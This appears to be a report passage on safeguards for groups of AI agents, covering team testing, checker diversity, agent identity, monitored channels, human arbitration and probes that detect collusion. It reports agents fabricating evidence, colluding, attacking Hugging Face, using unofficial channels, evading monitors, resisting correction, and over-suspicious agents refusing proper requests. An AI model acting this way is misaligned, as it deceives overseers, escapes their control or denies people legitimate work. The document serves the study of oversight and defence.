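Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system before release, with the agents arranged as they will be when deployed. Testers would start with a few agents and a narrow range of actions, then expand both. They would also introduce faults, such as a corrupted message or a missing helper, to see whether the group contains the problem or makes it worse.

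There is good evidence that groups of agents need their own safeguards. Agrawal and colleagues showed that corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible, and Shen and colleagues found that some teams behaved less ethically than a single agent running the same model.

The main drawback of testing teams of models is the number of runs required. To be 95% confident that a team fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Ten models can form 220 different teams of three if a team can include several copies of one model, so testing them all to this standard would take about 660,000 runs.

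A company also can't test another firm's agents without that firm's help. It can build stand-ins, but these will reflect its guesses about how the other agents behave. Test results go out of date too. A booking agent might pass a test alongside a handful of others and, six months later, be competing with dozens for the same places.

### Using different models for work and for checking

Models from different families make mistakes that only partly overlap, so a checker from another family should catch more errors than a copy of the model being checked. Reid and colleagues advise companies to find out which of their agents share a base model and to vary the base models, especially when one agent evaluates another.

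One of their examples shows the limits of this advice. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

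Diversity seems to help less when agents rely on a shared record that already contains an error. Checkers could therefore give their answers before seeing anyone else's, and shared files could show where their contents came from.

Using different models can have drawbacks for a leading developer. If no outside model matches its best one, the developer must accept a weaker checker. Using a competitor's model could also mean showing confidential work to a rival.

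### Tracing agents to a responsible party

Within one company, tracing agents mostly requires good records. Reid and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, linking it to a named person and logging its actions. If an agent can start others, shutting it down should shut them down too. When several companies are involved, each could sign its part of the log. This would commit the company to its record and let the others detect later changes, but the record could still be false.

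The technical standards largely exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open internet. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents each. An operator that can create many identities can have them recommend one another to build a false reputation. Linking each identity to a verified person would make this harder, but might require official documents and would reduce privacy.

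The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose depends on this kind of identification, because a court or overseer must know whose bond to take. But identification alone does not guarantee a quick response. OpenAI was running all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, yet it did not connect them to the break-in until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. And if harm results from many individually reasonable actions, even a complete log may not show that anyone did something wrong.

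### Approved channels and a way to report problems

Agents often need to communicate, and they are easier for people to supervise if they do so in known places. Reid and colleagues recommend monitored channels and, where possible, fixed forms instead of free text.

Reid and colleagues give the example of an assistant that asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney on behalf of a contractor. The booking agent wrongly assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with empty fields for the departure airport and cabin class would have prompted the booking agent to ask. Such misunderstandings are common. In one study they cite, about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents.

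An official channel does not stop agents from using others, as OpenAI found, so developers would still have to look for communication elsewhere.

Another safeguard would be an approved channel for agents to report misconduct. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had no obvious way to do this. It is uncertain whether agents would use such a channel.

False alarms are a likely drawback. If 1,000 agents each complete 20 tasks a day and make one mistaken report per 200 tasks, people will receive 100 mistaken reports daily. Tired reviewers may start to dismiss reports without reading them properly. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and planting known errors to see how many the reviewers catch. They also advise developers not to use monitors' scores in training, because agents may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

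### Asking a person to settle a conflict

Developers could train agents to let a person resolve conflicts, as some agents did in Anthropic's experiment with incompatible instructions. The off-switch game gives this proposal some theoretical support, but neither the game nor the experiment shows how reliably training could produce this behavior.

The agents must also know whom to ask. In a dispute between three users, each may repeat their original instruction, so the agents need someone with authority over all three. A manager could settle a dispute within a company. For disputes between companies, Reid and colleagues suggest naming an arbitrator in advance. They would also require a person to approve irreversible or high-value deals beforehand, and allow time to cancel a deal before it takes effect.

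A company whose agents wait for an answer may lose business to one whose agents don't. Critch expects this pressure to push boards out of decisions. A cancellation period that applied to every company would reduce that pressure, because no company could gain by skipping the wait.

Agents that ask for approval too often create a different problem, because people get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approved actions more often than new users but also interrupted their agents more often. This suggests that people can supervise agents without approving every step, if they notice when something is going wrong.

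### Detecting collusion inside the models

A monitor that reads only agents' messages may miss collusion if the messages look innocent. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Aaron Rose and colleagues at the University of Oxford looked at the models' internal activity instead. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise patterns associated with collusion, then combined the results across the group.

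Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that the best probing method for each of four model families detected collusion almost perfectly in a simulated card game, even though the probes were trained on a different kind of task. An AI monitor that read only the conversation and was told to look for suspicious behaviour flagged every game. The probes were less reliable in other unfamiliar situations.

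In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found a weakness in how researchers had tested such probes. Every colluding agent had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it. The table shows how well probes separated the groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

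| What the probe had to distinguish | Score |
|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, published method | 0.46 |
| Colluders from refusers, new probe trained on both | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely chose to collude from those that refused, instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents trained to collude from honest agents, no instruction at any point | 0.995 |

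The published method could not tell an agent that agreed to collude from one that refused. The last two results are more encouraging because they suggest that models' internal activity contains some sign of the decision itself. Each comparison has limits, though, because removing the instruction gives the probe unfamiliar material, which may lower its score, and the final probe may have picked up other traces of the agents' training.

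A score of 0.73 would not be enough for routine use. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of honest groups, that probe caught 45% of attempts to collude. Suppose 100 of 100,000 groups collude. The probe would catch 45 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real. The probe could help decide which groups deserve a closer look, but a company could not punish or shut down agents on its evidence alone.

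Probes take little compute to run, but they require access to a model's internal activity. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can get it for open models, but customers of a closed model do not have it. This requirement conflicts with the advice to use models from different companies, because following that advice may leave no single company able to inspect the whole group.

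### Training agents to cooperate or to resist

Training agents to be good teammates may also make them follow a group into wrongdoing, which is one possible explanation of the Hugging Face attack.

The opposite approach, training agents to resist hostile agents, also has dangers. Such training seems to have contributed to some Claude models' misconduct in the vending-machine simulation, though Opus 4.8, which did not receive it, was easier to swindle. Anderson warns that this training may also make agents less willing to accept correction from people.

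Developers can't solve this just by making agents more suspicious. Suppose, for example, that an agent receives 1,000 requests from other agents, 50 of which are improper.

| Agent | Proper requests refused | Improper requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting: accepts 98% of proper and 60% of improper requests | 19 | 30 |
| Suspicious: accepts 80% of proper and 10% of improper requests | 190 | 5 |
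| Better judge: accepts 98% of proper and 10% of improper requests | 19 | 5 |

An agent that is suspicious of requests does less harm but works less well with others. Only an agent with better judgment avoids this trade-off, and it needs some way to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

Separating information from authority may help. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents never treat another agent's message as proof of permission, and that they check their current authority before each sensitive action. An agent could then share findings freely and accept corrections from another agent, but still refuse an order that the other agent had no right to give. This would help an agent that mistook a message for permission, but not one that had decided to misbehave without encouragement.

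Developers could also train agents differently for different jobs. A monitor has less need to get along with the agents it watches, so it can be more suspicious than a worker, but it must still let people correct it.

To find out whether such training works, developers would need to measure both kinds of error in the same test. Otherwise they could report fewer improper actions only because their agents refused more requests of every kind. They would also need to check that agents trained to resist one another still stop when a person tells them to.
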